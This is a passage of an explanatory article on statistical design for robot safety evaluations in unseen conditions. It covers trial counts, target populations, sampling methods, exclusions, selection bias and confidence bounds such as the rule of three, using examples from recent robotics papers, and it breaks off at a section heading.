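# How many unseen test conditions a robot safety evaluation needs

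## What a safety test on unseen conditions measures

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand, as equations and rules. Many newer controllers, which robotics papers usually call policies, are learned. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, using many practice runs in simulation or recordings of people operating the robot, until the robot's motion scores well on some measure, such as reaching a goal without touching anything. Engineers can learn very little from those numbers about what the robot will do in front of a particular obstacle, so they run the robot and count what happens. A safety evaluation is a set of such runs plus a claim based on them, for instance that the robot will rarely hit anything in the buildings where its owner plans to use it.

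Suppose a hospital cart carries linen between wards. Its maker trains the controller in simulated corridors containing boxes and chairs, then tests the cart in a real corridor with a drip stand in the way. A trial is one run, from a start to a recorded outcome. The corridor with the stand in that spot is a condition, so ten runs there are ten trials in a single condition. Replacing the stand with a stepladder creates a new condition. A factor is a respect in which conditions differ, such as the obstacle's width, height or material, or the lighting. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, use "factor" in much the same sense, for a group of changes that affect a task in a common way. For example, dimming the lamps and moving them are separate changes that both belong to the lighting factor.

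The drip stand is also out-of-distribution, or OOD, meaning it is unlike the conditions in which the controller learned. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term and often leaves its meaning implicit. A drip stand is much thinner than a box, but it may be no taller than a stack of boxes and no shinier than a chair leg. The label is of little use to a reader unless the evaluator names the respect in which the condition is new. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) specifies both the factor and the size of the change in one experiment, where the training obstacles for a simulated drone were cylinders with a radius of 0.5 m and the test obstacles were cylinders with radii from 0.2 m to 1.0 m. Evaluations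 are often less specific than this. Gao and colleagues call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each research group picks its own kinds of novelty and seldom explains the choice.

Robots face such tests because nobody can list in advance everything that they will meet. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone over a city, which has to get past other drones, power lines and trees, not all of which its designers can foresee. A network can also come to depend on some regularity of its training data that fails elsewhere. A robot arm that in effect identifies pans by the kitchen behind them will go wrong when the pan is on a sofa. A perfect record on familiar obstacles cannot expose a dependence of that kind, since the regularity holds in every familiar test. (Familiar conditions are not automatically safe either: a model can fail on an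 ordinary input that happened to be rare in its training data.)

### A humanoid among ladders and hanging tubes

In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, with a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a depth camera. They trained its navigation controller entirely in simulation, in computer-generated rooms, outdoor terrain and multi-storey buildings, with rewards for progress towards a goal and a penalty for each body part touching an obstacle. The navigation controller outputs a walking velocity five times a second, and a separate walking controller turns this into steps.

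For half of the runs the researchers put a safety filter between the two. A safety filter is a separate layer that changes a controller's command when the command would lead to a collision. This one takes the laser points, removes the ground, marks the occupied cells on a flat grid of 5 cm squares, and widens the occupied area by the robot's radius. It then computes a function *h* over the grid that is zero at the edge of the occupied area and positive in free space. Whatever velocity the navigation controller asks for, the filter passes on the closest velocity that satisfies

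dh/dt ≥ −0.75 *h*,

so that *h* never shrinks faster than a fixed proportion of its current value. Far from any obstacle *h* is large and the rule rarely changes anything. Close to an obstacle *h* is nearly zero, and the robot may hardly approach at all. The filter has no training set of its own, so an odd shape is no stranger to it than a box, provided that the scanner returns points from it.

The test had three environments. One contained solid, convex obstacles like those in the controller's training, another contained two ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out of them, and the last had thin cardboard tubes hanging at head height. The researchers chose ten pairs of start and goal points and ran each pair in every environment, once with the filter and once without, for a total of 60 runs. They mapped the room beforehand to place the robot accurately, but the navigation controller had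 no access to the map.

| Obstacles | Safety filter | Goal reached | Collisions | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (solid, convex) | off | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 ± 1.5 |
| Familiar (solid, convex) | on | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.7 ± 2.1 |
| Ladders with protruding tubes | off | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.5 ± 1.7 |
| Ladders with protruding tubes | on | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.0 ± 5.8 |
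| Thin hanging tubes | off | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| Thin hanging tubes | on | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.9 ± 1.7 |

The robot reached its goal in every run, including those in which it hit something. It was fastest on average among the hanging tubes with the filter off, where it also collided most. A success rate therefore can't replace a collision count, and readers have to check which of the two a paper reports. Some papers combine them. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026), another humanoid study, lets a trial continue after a contact but does not count that trial as a "clean" success. By that rule, the unfiltered humanoid would have scored at most six out of ten among the hanging tubes.

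It is less obvious what made the obstacles new. The simulated training obstacles already included railings, floating objects and thin features, so thinness alone cannot explain it. For the hanging tubes, Compton and colleagues point to the exceptionally small target they present to the laser scanner. The ladders seem to be new in shape, since the familiar obstacles were solid and convex. In their results table, the researchers label only the ladders "out-of-distribution". They label the tubes "adversarial" because they chose them as likely to defeat the sensor. That is a sensible way to look for a weakness, but 4 of 10 does not estimate how often this robot would hit hanging objects in general, because the tubes were not sampled from a collection of hanging objects.

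The researchers conclude that the controller performs worse among obstacles outside its training distribution, and that the filter "ensures" collision avoidance there without lowering the rate at which the robot reaches its goal. The second conclusion rests on 20 filtered runs past two arrangements of obstacles. "Ensures" is a strong word for that evidence, and it would take a statistical test to assess whether the gap between the filtered and unfiltered runs could be chance. But the researchers don't claim a failure rate for these obstacles or any wider class of them, and it would be unfair to infer one from the paper. The paper is about getting a humanoid from one floor of a building to another without a map, and the obstacle test is a short part of the results. For the main comparison, in simulation, the researchers used 1,024 starting positions and gave confidence intervals.

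They also report four long demonstration runs in real buildings and outdoors, with paths of up to 100 m and no collisions. In one run they covered a glass door and window with a cardboard sheet, because a laser scanner does not reliably register glass and the robot might have tried to walk through. They disclose this and name transparent obstacles as a significant drawback of the system. A collision count covers only the conditions that testers leave in, and in this run they had removed one they knew could cause a collision.

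### How many trials robot papers run

Ten trials per condition is common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 report experiments on a real robot, but 19 of the 89 don't report the number of trials. Of the other 70, 39 give a count per task or condition. The median count is 15 and the most common is 10, used in 16 of the 39 papers. Another 24 papers give only a total, ranging from 12 to 750 trials, and seven give a count without making clear what it covers. Forty of the 113 papers claim that the controller generalises to unseen objects, and half of those tested it on ten objects or fewer.

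The survey's figures need some caution. Abuelsamen used a language model to help read the papers, and treats the coverage figures as floors, because a number that the reading missed looks exactly like a number that a paper never gave. One re-check alone raised the tally of papers with a stated trial count from 55 to 70. The survey also puts the yearly median since 2024 near twenty, which sits oddly beside an overall median of 15 in a literature that is mostly recent. Either number is small, though, and the same picture appears in a neighbouring field. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tabulated 13 papers on vision-language-action models, which are controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. The usual count was 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the 13 gave a confidence interval. (Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company and was making the case for its own benchmark,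 but anyone can check the table.)

Trial counts are small partly because each hardware trial takes someone's time and may break the robot. *Saranga* (2026), a study of palm-sized drones that navigate by ultrasound, flew each obstacle course at least 20 times, a number set by how many flights six charged batteries would allow. Practical limits like this are probably common, but they have nothing to do with what the flights were supposed to show. Counts are also small in simulation, where extra runs are easy. The simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten runs per task. It warns that the result for any single task is only a coarse indicator, and recommends at least 100 runs for drawing conclusions about one task.

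Derajić tested obstacle avoidance on a wheeled delivery robot that drove at a constant forward speed, so it could not stop in front of an obstacle. Derajić ran ten trials per method, each with a randomised layout of static obstacles. Three motion planners without a safety filter completed 2, 4 and 7 of the ten layouts. The weakest of these planners completed all ten when either of two learned safety filters was added, although both filters had learned from synthetic data alone. The thesis dates from October 2026, but the work is somewhat older, since the preprint *ORN-CBF* (2025) already lists hardware results for the same five methods.

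In discussing a different experiment in the thesis, in which pedestrians crossed the robot's path, Derajić warns that the percentages have substantial sampling uncertainty and that readers should take them as evidence from the tested trials, not as general success rates. The same warning applies to the ten layouts.

Some other recent tests are even smaller. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* uses five trials for each method on each type of flooring. *UEREBot* (2026) is larger, with 200 real trials of a four-legged robot among boxes and chairs, with people approaching fast, thrown balls and pokes from a stick. Those trials were spread over rooms, corridors, grass, slopes and steps, so each setting had well under 200, but the study shows that a research group can run hundreds of hardware trials.

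### Three questions that one count can raise

If a reader learns that the humanoid collided in 4 of 10 runs among hanging tubes, what they can conclude depends on which of three questions they are asking.

Readers may want to know how often this controller fails when the robot crosses the room from one point to another, with the same tubes in the same places. Ten runs give direct evidence of that rate, but they leave a wide range of possible values, which a standard calculation gives. Another hundred runs past the same tubes would narrow that range a great deal. The only serious worry is whether the ten start and goal pairs are typical of the crossings that matter.

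Or they may want to know how often the controller would fail in new conditions, which is what a buyer or a regulator usually cares about. To answer that, someone must specify the new conditions and how common each one is. Those conditions and their frequencies make up the target population, and the failure rate is the probability that a trial in a condition drawn from it ends in the failure being counted. Another hundred runs past the same tubes would help little here, because they would all test one arrangement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that the statistical bound from 20 successes in 20 trials does not establish robustness once the conditions shift. For claims about unseen objects, Abuelsamen therefore sets the required sample in objects first and trials second.

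The number ten counts different things in the humanoid and delivery-robot experiments. The humanoid was tested on one arrangement of tubes from ten starting points, while the delivery robot was tested once in each of ten layouts. Derajić's design gives less evidence about any single layout and more about the next one, at least if the same randomising procedure generates it. It would still give little evidence about a corridor full of drip stands.

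The remaining question is whether one controller is safer than another, or whether a controller is safer with a filter than without. A test can answer this clearly even when both failure rates are unknown, because the two controllers can face identical conditions. To allow this, Compton and colleagues gave each filtered run an unfiltered partner with the same start, goal and obstacles, forming a matched pair. The comparison then depends on how often the two runs in a pair end differently.

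Even a comparison requires deciding which failures count. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) compares two controllers on a tight turn around a rubbish bin and a planter, with three runs for each. With the first controller, the person holding the robot's handle hit the bin in all three runs. With the second, the person stayed clear every time, but the robot touched the planter in two runs. If only the person's collisions count, the second controller looks much safer. If the robot's contact with the planter counts equally, the first controller failed in three runs and the second in two, and three runs each are too few to tell which is safer.

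## Stating the claim and choosing the conditions

An evaluator should write down the claim before running any trials, because the same count can be relevant to several questions. A claim about a failure rate has five parts: the failure counted, the target population, the highest rate the robot's owner will tolerate, the confidence level, and the rule for when testing stops. For the linen cart, the claim might read: "On weekday trips between wards in this hospital, the cart touches a person or an object on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. We will assert this only if we can do so with 95 percent confidence after a number of trips that we fix today."

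The definition of failure has to cover ambiguous cases in advance. If a porter grabs the cart just before it hits a drip stand, the trial contains no collision only because the porter intervened. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested robot controllers at many real sites, let evaluators end a run that risked damage and counted it as a failure. Without a rule like this, attentive operators lower the recorded failure rate by preventing collisions. The definition also needs a unit, such as a trip or an hour, because the rate depends on it.

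The tolerable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. A cart that makes 200 trips a day and touches something on 1 trip in 1,000 will do so about once every five days. That may be acceptable if it brushes against a curtain but not if it hits a patient, so the two failures would then need separate claims. The confidence level limits how often an evaluation wrongly concludes that a controller's failure rate is below the tolerable rate. At 95 percent confidence, this happens in at most 5 percent of repeated evaluations.

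People tend to leave out the stopping rule, which can ruin an otherwise sound test. Suppose a controller collides on 1 trip in 10 and its maker wants to report 20 clean trips in a row. If the maker commits to exactly 20 trips, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the maker may restart the count after every collision, a run of 20 clean trips is certain to occur eventually, after about 72 trips on average. Sometimes there are good reasons to stop a test early. Nguyen and colleagues planned 25 trials per task, but stopped testing one controller after a single trial on a drawer task and another after nine trials on a microwave task, because continuing was unsafe. They scored the missing trials as zero. This prevents an early stop from making the controller look better, but a score of 0 out of 25 with 24 trials never run reflects a scoring decision and is no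 longer an estimate.

### Four claims about one humanoid

A limit on a failure rate is only one of the things that people try to establish by testing robots. Here are four claims that someone might make about the humanoid among the ladders and hanging tubes:

- The unfiltered robot can walk into a cardboard tube hanging at head height.
- In the corridors and stairwells of a named building, the filtered robot touches an obstacle on fewer than 5 percent of crossings, with 95 percent confidence.
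- Among these ladders and tubes, the robot collides less often with the safety filter than without it.
- The filtered robot has made all ten crossings in each of the three environments without a collision.

One case is enough to show that a failure exists. Compton and colleagues recorded four collisions with the tubes, which is enough regardless of how they chose the tubes or how many runs it took. Someone should still check the recording, in case a tube fell on the robot. No number of runs without a collision can establish that the robot never hits a tube.

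The claim about the named building requires much more, because the evaluator has to sample conditions from that building by a known method and test enough of them. The humanoid experiment did neither, and wasn't meant to, so its 20 filtered runs past new obstacles don't settle this claim.

To compare the robot with and without the filter, the evaluator needs to test both versions under the same conditions. The experiment does this by pairing each filtered run with an unfiltered one. The robot had six collisions without the filter and none with it, which favours the filter, and a later section tests whether the difference could be luck. The comparison holds for the ladders and tubes tested. Extending it to other obstacles requires either a wider sample or an argument about how the filter works.

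The last of the four is a claim of coverage. It needs a declared list and a record that every item on it was run, which the experiment supplies: three environments times ten crossings, all collision-free with the filter on. The claim involves no probability, and nothing off the list comes into it. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses a fixed list in this way. Its evaluators set up the same stored layouts for every controller, run ten trials per task, and have three people score each recording under a double-blind protocol. (Lists that combine several factors quickly grow too long to run in full, and a later section covers combinatorial designs, which shorten them.)

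Most overstatement in this area comes from gathering evidence for one of these claims and then stating another. "The robot is safe around unseen obstacles" sounds like a statement about a rate, but the evidence is usually that the robot passed a short list of test conditions.

### Why "unseen" does not define a population

An unseen obstacle is any obstacle the robot did not encounter in training. For a given robot, these may include ladders, ropes, wet floors, glass doors and forklifts. Evaluators cannot sample unseen obstacles without first deciding which ones to include and how common each one is.

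Results from *MESA*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026), show how much the choice of conditions matters. The researchers trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on one set of demonstrations and tested it on several sets of tasks, each new in one specified way. It succeeded in 68.6 percent of trials when objects lay on a half of the table where they had never been in training, 55.4 percent with new examples of familiar kinds of object, 46.7 percent with new combinations of familiar steps, and 26.4 percent with kinds of object absent from training. A report could accurately call any of these the success rate on unseen conditions. Some of the spread may come from differences between the tasks in each set, which would also explain why the model did better with new positions than on its familiar tasks, where it scored 62.8 percent. When the researchers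 compared matching tasks, controllers generally did worse under the new conditions.

An average success rate means little unless the reader knows how often each condition occurs, so omitting those frequencies matters as much as omitting the list of conditions. In RoboColosseum, evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Controllers completed 30.7 percent of runs on tasks rated 1 to 4, and 0.4 percent on tasks rated 9 or 10. At those rates, the overall success rate would be about 28 percent with nine easy tasks for every very hard one, but about 3 percent for the same controllers if the proportions were reversed. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the trend may partly reflect which robots and tasks fell into each group. The evaluators also seem to have recorded their ratings along with the results, so watching a robot fail may have made some tasks look harder than they were. Even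 if the true gap were smaller, the average would still depend on the mix of tasks.

Test conditions can be unseen only in a weak sense and still come from a well-defined population. For their main simulated comparison, Compton and colleagues generated the terrain with the same program that had produced the training terrain, using a different random seed. The robot had never encountered those particular rooms and stairs, but they were of the same kinds as before. The population is all the terrain the program can produce, weighted by how often it produces each kind. Unlike the hanging tubes, the 1,024 simulated starts can therefore support a claim about a rate, provided the claim is limited to terrain generated this way.

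### Building a population

For a robot that will work in known buildings, the most direct source of test conditions is a survey of those buildings. Someone visits the corridors at randomly chosen times and records what stands in them, because a surveyor who comes at ten each morning will miss the breakfast trolleys. If half the corridors are nearly always empty and the robot spends most of its day in the other half, the survey should weight each corridor by the number of trips through it, since the claim is about trips.

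Incident logs, by contrast, point to conditions that have already caused trouble, including ones that a survey of ordinary mornings would never record. They are a poor source of frequencies because a log of collisions with drip stands doesn't include the thousands of times a cart passed one safely. Logs also depend on who or what was driving, since a porter pushing a trolley hits different things from a robot with a laser scanner at knee height, and staff may not report minor contacts.

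A tester can sample objects at random from a catalogue, such as a hospital's equipment inventory. The tester needs to correct the catalogue's frequencies to reflect how often the robot will encounter each object, because the hospital may own 400 drip stands and keep 300 of them in a store room. The catalogue will also omit objects that visitors and contractors bring in, so a tester who relies on it might try every model of wheelchair but never a child's scooter.

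The remaining source is a parameterised generator, a program that produces conditions from a set of adjustable quantities, such as the number, width, height and spacing of the obstacles. Wilcox and colleagues built one that takes a task outline and a set of object categories and produces scenes with different layouts and irrelevant objects. It can also vary textures and the camera's position. A generator defines the population exactly and can produce any number of samples, but the population includes only conditions that its parameters can describe. The drone test described earlier used cylinders with radii from 0.2 m to 1.0 m, and changing the radius cannot produce a different kind of obstacle, such as a ladder.

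In practice an evaluator would combine these, for example by using a survey to set the ranges and frequencies in a generator, and the incident log to find factors the survey had left out.

A taxonomy published by Gao and colleagues helps in deciding which factors to record. It starts from a base task and sorts changes to it by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the images the robot starts from, semantic if it alters the wording of the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. A change can be of more than one type, which gives seven possible categories. The taxonomy has 22 axes within these categories, each a group of similar factors. For example, one visual axis covers generic image changes such as lighting and blur, while an axis that is both visual and behavioural covers the size and shape of objects.

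The taxonomy was written for robot arms that follow instructions, but part of it applies to other robots. For a robot that receives a goal position and no words, the semantic axes don't apply, which leaves 11 of the 22. Checking a test plan against those 11 exposes gaps. For example, the humanoid's three environments differed in the shape, thickness and height of the obstacles, so they provide no evidence about slippery floors, which belong to an axis of hidden changes to the scene. The taxonomy also omits some conditions a mobile robot faces, such as people walking through while it moves. Gao and colleagues describe their axes as empirically derived and expect others to add to them. The taxonomy helps an evaluator describe a population of conditions, but it contains no frequencies, so the proportions still have to come from the survey or the generator.

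### Declaring exclusions

Every population excludes some conditions, and the evaluator should state which. Compton and colleagues, for example, covered a glass door with cardboard, which left uncovered glass out of their tests. In the taxonomy, uncovered glass across a doorway is close to a hidden change to the scene, because the scanner's readings may be much the same as when the doorway was open, but the robot should do something entirely different.

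The evaluator can handle this honestly in two ways. One is to define the population as buildings in which staff have covered any glass near the robot's route. The cardboard then belongs in the test, because it will also be there when the robot is at work, and someone at the site has to keep it there. The other is to leave the glass in the population, run the robot toward it under supervision, and count the collisions. This choice can change the result. Suppose one crossing in ten passes an uncovered glass door, and the robot walks into the glass on one in five of those crossings. That adds 2 percentage points to the collision rate, so a claim of "under 1 percent" would be false for the second population even if it were true for the first.

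An exclusion works only if somebody can check it before the run, as with "no uncovered glass within two metres of the route". An exclusion such as "no situations in which the scanner fails to register an obstacle" doesn't work, because people would discover most of those situations by watching the robot hit something, and the exclusion would then remove failures that the evaluation is meant to count. For the same reason, evaluators should not discard a collision afterwards as a sensor fault if the sensor is part of the robot.

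It also helps to state how much of the original population an exclusion removes. Excluding uncovered glass barely narrows the claim if it occurs on 1 percent of routes, but if it occurs on 40 percent, the claim covers only 60 percent of the routes the owner probably had in mind. Some exclusions result from how a test works and are easier to overlook. For example, the humanoid needed an accurately placed goal, which Compton and colleagues call a strong assumption, so their results apply to crossings where the robot has one.

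### Random, stratified, hand-picked and hard conditions

Once the population exists on paper, someone has to choose conditions from it. The method of choosing limits what the results can support.

| Conditions | How the tester chooses them | What a pass supports | What a failure supports | How the design goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By lot from the whole population | An upper limit on the population's failure rate | An estimate of that rate | Small samples miss rare kinds of condition |
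| Stratified | By lot within each of several groups | A limit for each group, and for the population after weighting | An estimate for that group | The weights are wrong, or the tester forgets them |
| Hand-picked | By judgement | A statement about those conditions only | Proof that the failure can happen | The tester favours what is convenient |
| Deliberately hard | By looking for a weakness | A wider claim only if nothing else is harder | Proof that the failure can happen, often with its cause | Something else is hard in another way |

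The choice of conditions is random only if the tester uses each condition as drawn. A tester who draws "third floor, 7 a.m.", finds the corridor jammed with trolleys and moves to a quieter one has replaced a hard condition with an easy one, and will probably do so again. Even when the tester follows the draw, 20 random conditions have a 36 percent chance of missing a kind of condition that makes up 5 percent of the population.

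Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the population into groups and sampling each one. If group *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the population and the robot fails in *x*ₖ of *n*ₖ trials there, the estimated overall failure rate is

*w*₁*x*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂/*n*₂ + …

Suppose 70 percent of the cart's trips meet an empty corridor, 25 percent meet wheeled equipment and 5 percent meet something thin or hanging. The tester runs 40 trials of each and counts 0, 2 and 10 collisions, respectively. Weighting each collision rate by its share of trips gives an estimate of 2.5 percent. Dividing the 12 collisions by the 120 trials gives 10 percent, four times as high, because a third of the trials used thin or hanging objects, which the cart meets on only 5 percent of its trips. A later section applies the same correction to hard cases that testers have sampled on purpose.

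Most published robot tests use hand-picked conditions, which is fine if their claims match those conditions. Gao and colleagues built a benchmark from their own taxonomy, with four base tasks and 55 changes to them, covering 13 of the taxonomy's 22 axes. They ran three controllers five times in each condition, for 885 trials. They left out axes that did not suit their tasks and say they chose the axes and factors they thought would best demonstrate the taxonomy's usefulness. The results show where each controller is weak. But an average over the 55 changes would depend on the researchers' choices, and a different 55 could change it a lot.

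Deliberately hard conditions are the most efficient way to find a failure. The unfiltered humanoid hit the hanging tubes on 4 of 10 crossings. If thin hanging objects appeared on 1 crossing in 100 and the robot hit them at the same rate, random crossings would produce such a collision only about once in 250. The researchers chose the tubes because they give the laser a small target, so the collisions also suggest what to fix.

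A pass on hard conditions is more difficult to interpret. It shows that the robot will cope with milder conditions if the test contains the worst case, meaning that nothing in the population is harder in another way. That is a strong assumption and often false. The filtered humanoid passed the hanging tubes ten times out of ten because the scanner returned enough points from them. Clear glass may return none, which would leave the filter with no data on the glass. Moving obstacles are hard for a different reason. The filter's rule, as Compton and colleagues write it, counts only the change in *h* caused by the robot's own movement, so a trolley rolling towards the robot could close the gap in a way that the rule doesn't account for.

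Some evidence from robot arms suggests that difficulty doesn't run along a single scale. Gao and colleagues checked whether controllers that did well on one axis also did well on others. The average correlation between purely visual axes was 0.84, so controllers that did well with new surface colours also tended to do well with new camera angles. Between axes in different categories, it was 0.02. The comparison included so few controllers that the exact figures are not very reliable, but the results don't support the idea that passing one hard kind of test predicts passing another.

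Which conditions are hard also depends on the controller, so hard cases found for one controller can make the next one look safer than it is. In the two-armed version of MESA, π0.5 fell from 68.7 percent on familiar tasks to 18.6 percent with new kinds of object. Wilcox and colleagues also connected a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to the simulated arms without training it on the tasks. It scored 41.2 percent on the familiar tasks and 52.4 percent with the new kinds of object. A tester who reused π0.5's weak points as a stress test for the language model would have picked some of the conditions where it did better.

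### Choosing conditions after seeing results

All four designs assume that the tester picks the conditions before knowing how the robot does in them. Breaking that assumption can produce nearly any result. Suppose the cart runs ten times through each of ten arrangements of obstacles, and its true collision rate is 20 percent in every one. By chance alone, the worst arrangement will show about four collisions on average, and there is a 68 percent chance that at least one arrangement will show none. If a critic published only the worst arrangement, or the maker published only one with no collisions, the count would be accurate but would mislead readers about the true rate.

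This bias easily affects comparisons. Suppose a tester keeps trying obstacles on an unfiltered robot until it hits one several times, then switches the filter on and repeats the runs. Some of the unfiltered collisions were bad luck that would not have recurred, so part of the improvement attributed to the filter would have happened without it. An easy remedy is to discard the runs that led to the choice of obstacles and test both versions afresh. The tester can also guard against the bias by choosing obstacles for a reason that can be written down in advance, like the tubes' small laser target.

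Developers can cause a slower version of the same problem without choosing any conditions. They test a controller on a set of obstacles, change something, test again on the same set, and keep the changes that help. After enough rounds, the obstacles have become training conditions, even if the controller never learned from them directly. Wilcox and colleagues describe what may be a related case in LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark that is still heavily used. Recent controllers succeed on it more than 98 percent of the time, but current controllers score close to zero on altered versions that other groups made to test generalisation. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to training data that encourages overfitting, which is a different mechanism from repeated tuning on the test. In both cases, a nearly perfect score is very weak evidence of how a controller will perform under slightly different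 conditions.

The usual protection is to hold some conditions back. Someone outside the development team chooses them, nobody runs the controller in them until it is final, and the team reports the first result. If the robot fails and the developers fix it, they need new conditions for the next attempt, because they have learned from the old ones. A generator makes new conditions easy to produce, since a new random seed gives new layouts, but developers can still tune to patterns shared by all its layouts, such as a gap that is always wide enough to walk through. Fixed and stored layouts, like those in RoboDojo, give every controller identical conditions but are the most exposed to repeated tuning.

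### RoboArena and variety from many sites

One person choosing obstacles will have habits, and a held-back set from the same person will share them. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by having evaluators at seven universities choose the scenes, all using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two controllers at random and assigned them to an evaluator without identifying them. The evaluator arranged a scene of their choice and wrote an instruction for the robot. They then ran the controllers one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scored how far each got, and said which was better. The organisers encouraged evaluators to vary their scenes. Even when a robot stayed in one place, evaluators often changed the lighting, camera position, tablecloth and objects.

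The researchers collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven controllers. To check the resulting ranking, they had evaluators run the other five controllers on each task too, for a total of 4,284 runs. The pairwise ranking agreed with the ranking from all the runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per controller did. This is good evidence that scattered pairwise comparisons can substitute for exhaustive testing, but weaker evidence that RoboArena's scenes are the right ones, because the exhaustive ranking used the same scenes. The conventional test agreed less with that ranking partly because it sampled a different population.

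RoboArena's population is the set of tasks that robotics researchers at seven universities thought worth trying with one arm. *Position* (2026), a paper on automatic scoring of robot behaviour, sorted 723 RoboArena tasks by type. Picking up and placing objects on a tabletop accounted for 427 of them, or 59 percent, while pouring accounted for 30. Those proportions would be unlikely in a kitchen or a hospital. They can also change over time, because evaluators can adapt their tasks to what controllers can do. Atreya and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it probably is one for ranking controllers. But it would be a problem for measuring a failure rate, since evaluators who set harder tasks as controllers improve could keep the rate constant indefinitely.

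Before a new controller joins RoboArena's pool, a specially trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene, and only controllers that pass go out to the other sites. This protects the robots, but it also removes the most dangerous controllers before anyone starts counting, so a buyer could not use RoboArena's records to learn how often newly submitted controllers behave dangerously. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to vary one factor at a time in a design like this, and they recommend smaller targeted tests for that purpose, citing the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues. They also acknowledge that they haven't studied evaluators who deliberately distort the results.

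Volunteers can also distort results less deliberately. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often failed to finish the controller evaluations assigned to them, and that the leaderboard now marks entries with few samples. The post discusses this under the heading of benchmark hacking but gives no reason for the unfinished work. If the teams ran out of time, the results are only less precise, but if some stopped when a favoured controller was losing, the remaining comparisons are biased, and marking the small samples won't correct that.

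RoboColosseum extends the same idea by using paid operators instead of volunteers. Over 41 days, they made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, each with its own task. The sites included homes in Malaysia, factories in China and campus buildings in Singapore. This is much more variety than seven laboratories can offer, but the evaluators still invented the tasks, and each had to be feasible with the objects available. An obstacle test for a humanoid could use a similar network without letting evaluators choose the conditions. Staff at each building would run the robot at random times, past whatever was in the corridor, so the results would describe those corridors in their usual state.

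## How many independent tests a failure rate needs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run one trial in each condition, with every condition drawn at random from the target population. Suppose the linen cart's evaluator draws 59 trips at random from the hospital's schedule, has the cart make each trip once, and records no contact with anything. The evaluator can then work out how low a failure rate this record supports, using little more than the rule for multiplying probabilities. (Fifty-nine runs past the same drip stand would need a different calculation, which the next section covers.)

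### From clean trials to an upper bound

Call the unknown failure rate *p*. One trip is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trips are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the cart's true failure rate were 10 percent, it would have only a 0.2 percent chance of making 59 clean trips in a row, so the evaluator can dismiss that rate. At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance is 55 percent, and the clean record is no surprise. The usual convention is to dismiss every rate that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The borderline rate solves

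(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper confidence bound at the 95 percent level. For 59 clean trips it is just under 5 percent.

If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 2.996. The rule slightly overstates the bound, so it errs on the side of caution. It gives 15 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 6 percent after 50, while the exact figures in *Physical AI* are 13.9 and 5.8 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

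An evaluator can also plan to tolerate one failure. The probability of a pass then includes the chance of exactly one failure, so the equation becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
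| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one failure makes the test a little under 60 percent longer, and claiming a failure rate one-tenth as high makes it about ten times as long. The cart's maker wanted to claim fewer than 1 contact in 1,000 trips, which would require 15 days without a contact at 200 trips a day. A later section covers rates too low for anyone to run enough trials.

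The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is. A humanoid with a laser scanner and two cameras needs the same 59 trials without a failure as a cart with a bumper switch to support a claim that its failure rate is under 5 percent. The number also doesn't depend on how many different conditions the population contains, as long as the evaluator draws from all of them at random. Published tests are typically much smaller. The median in Abuelsamen's survey is 15 trials, and even with no failures, that gives an upper bound of 18 percent on the failure rate, too high to support a claim of "under 10 percent".

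### Ten clean crossings by a humanoid

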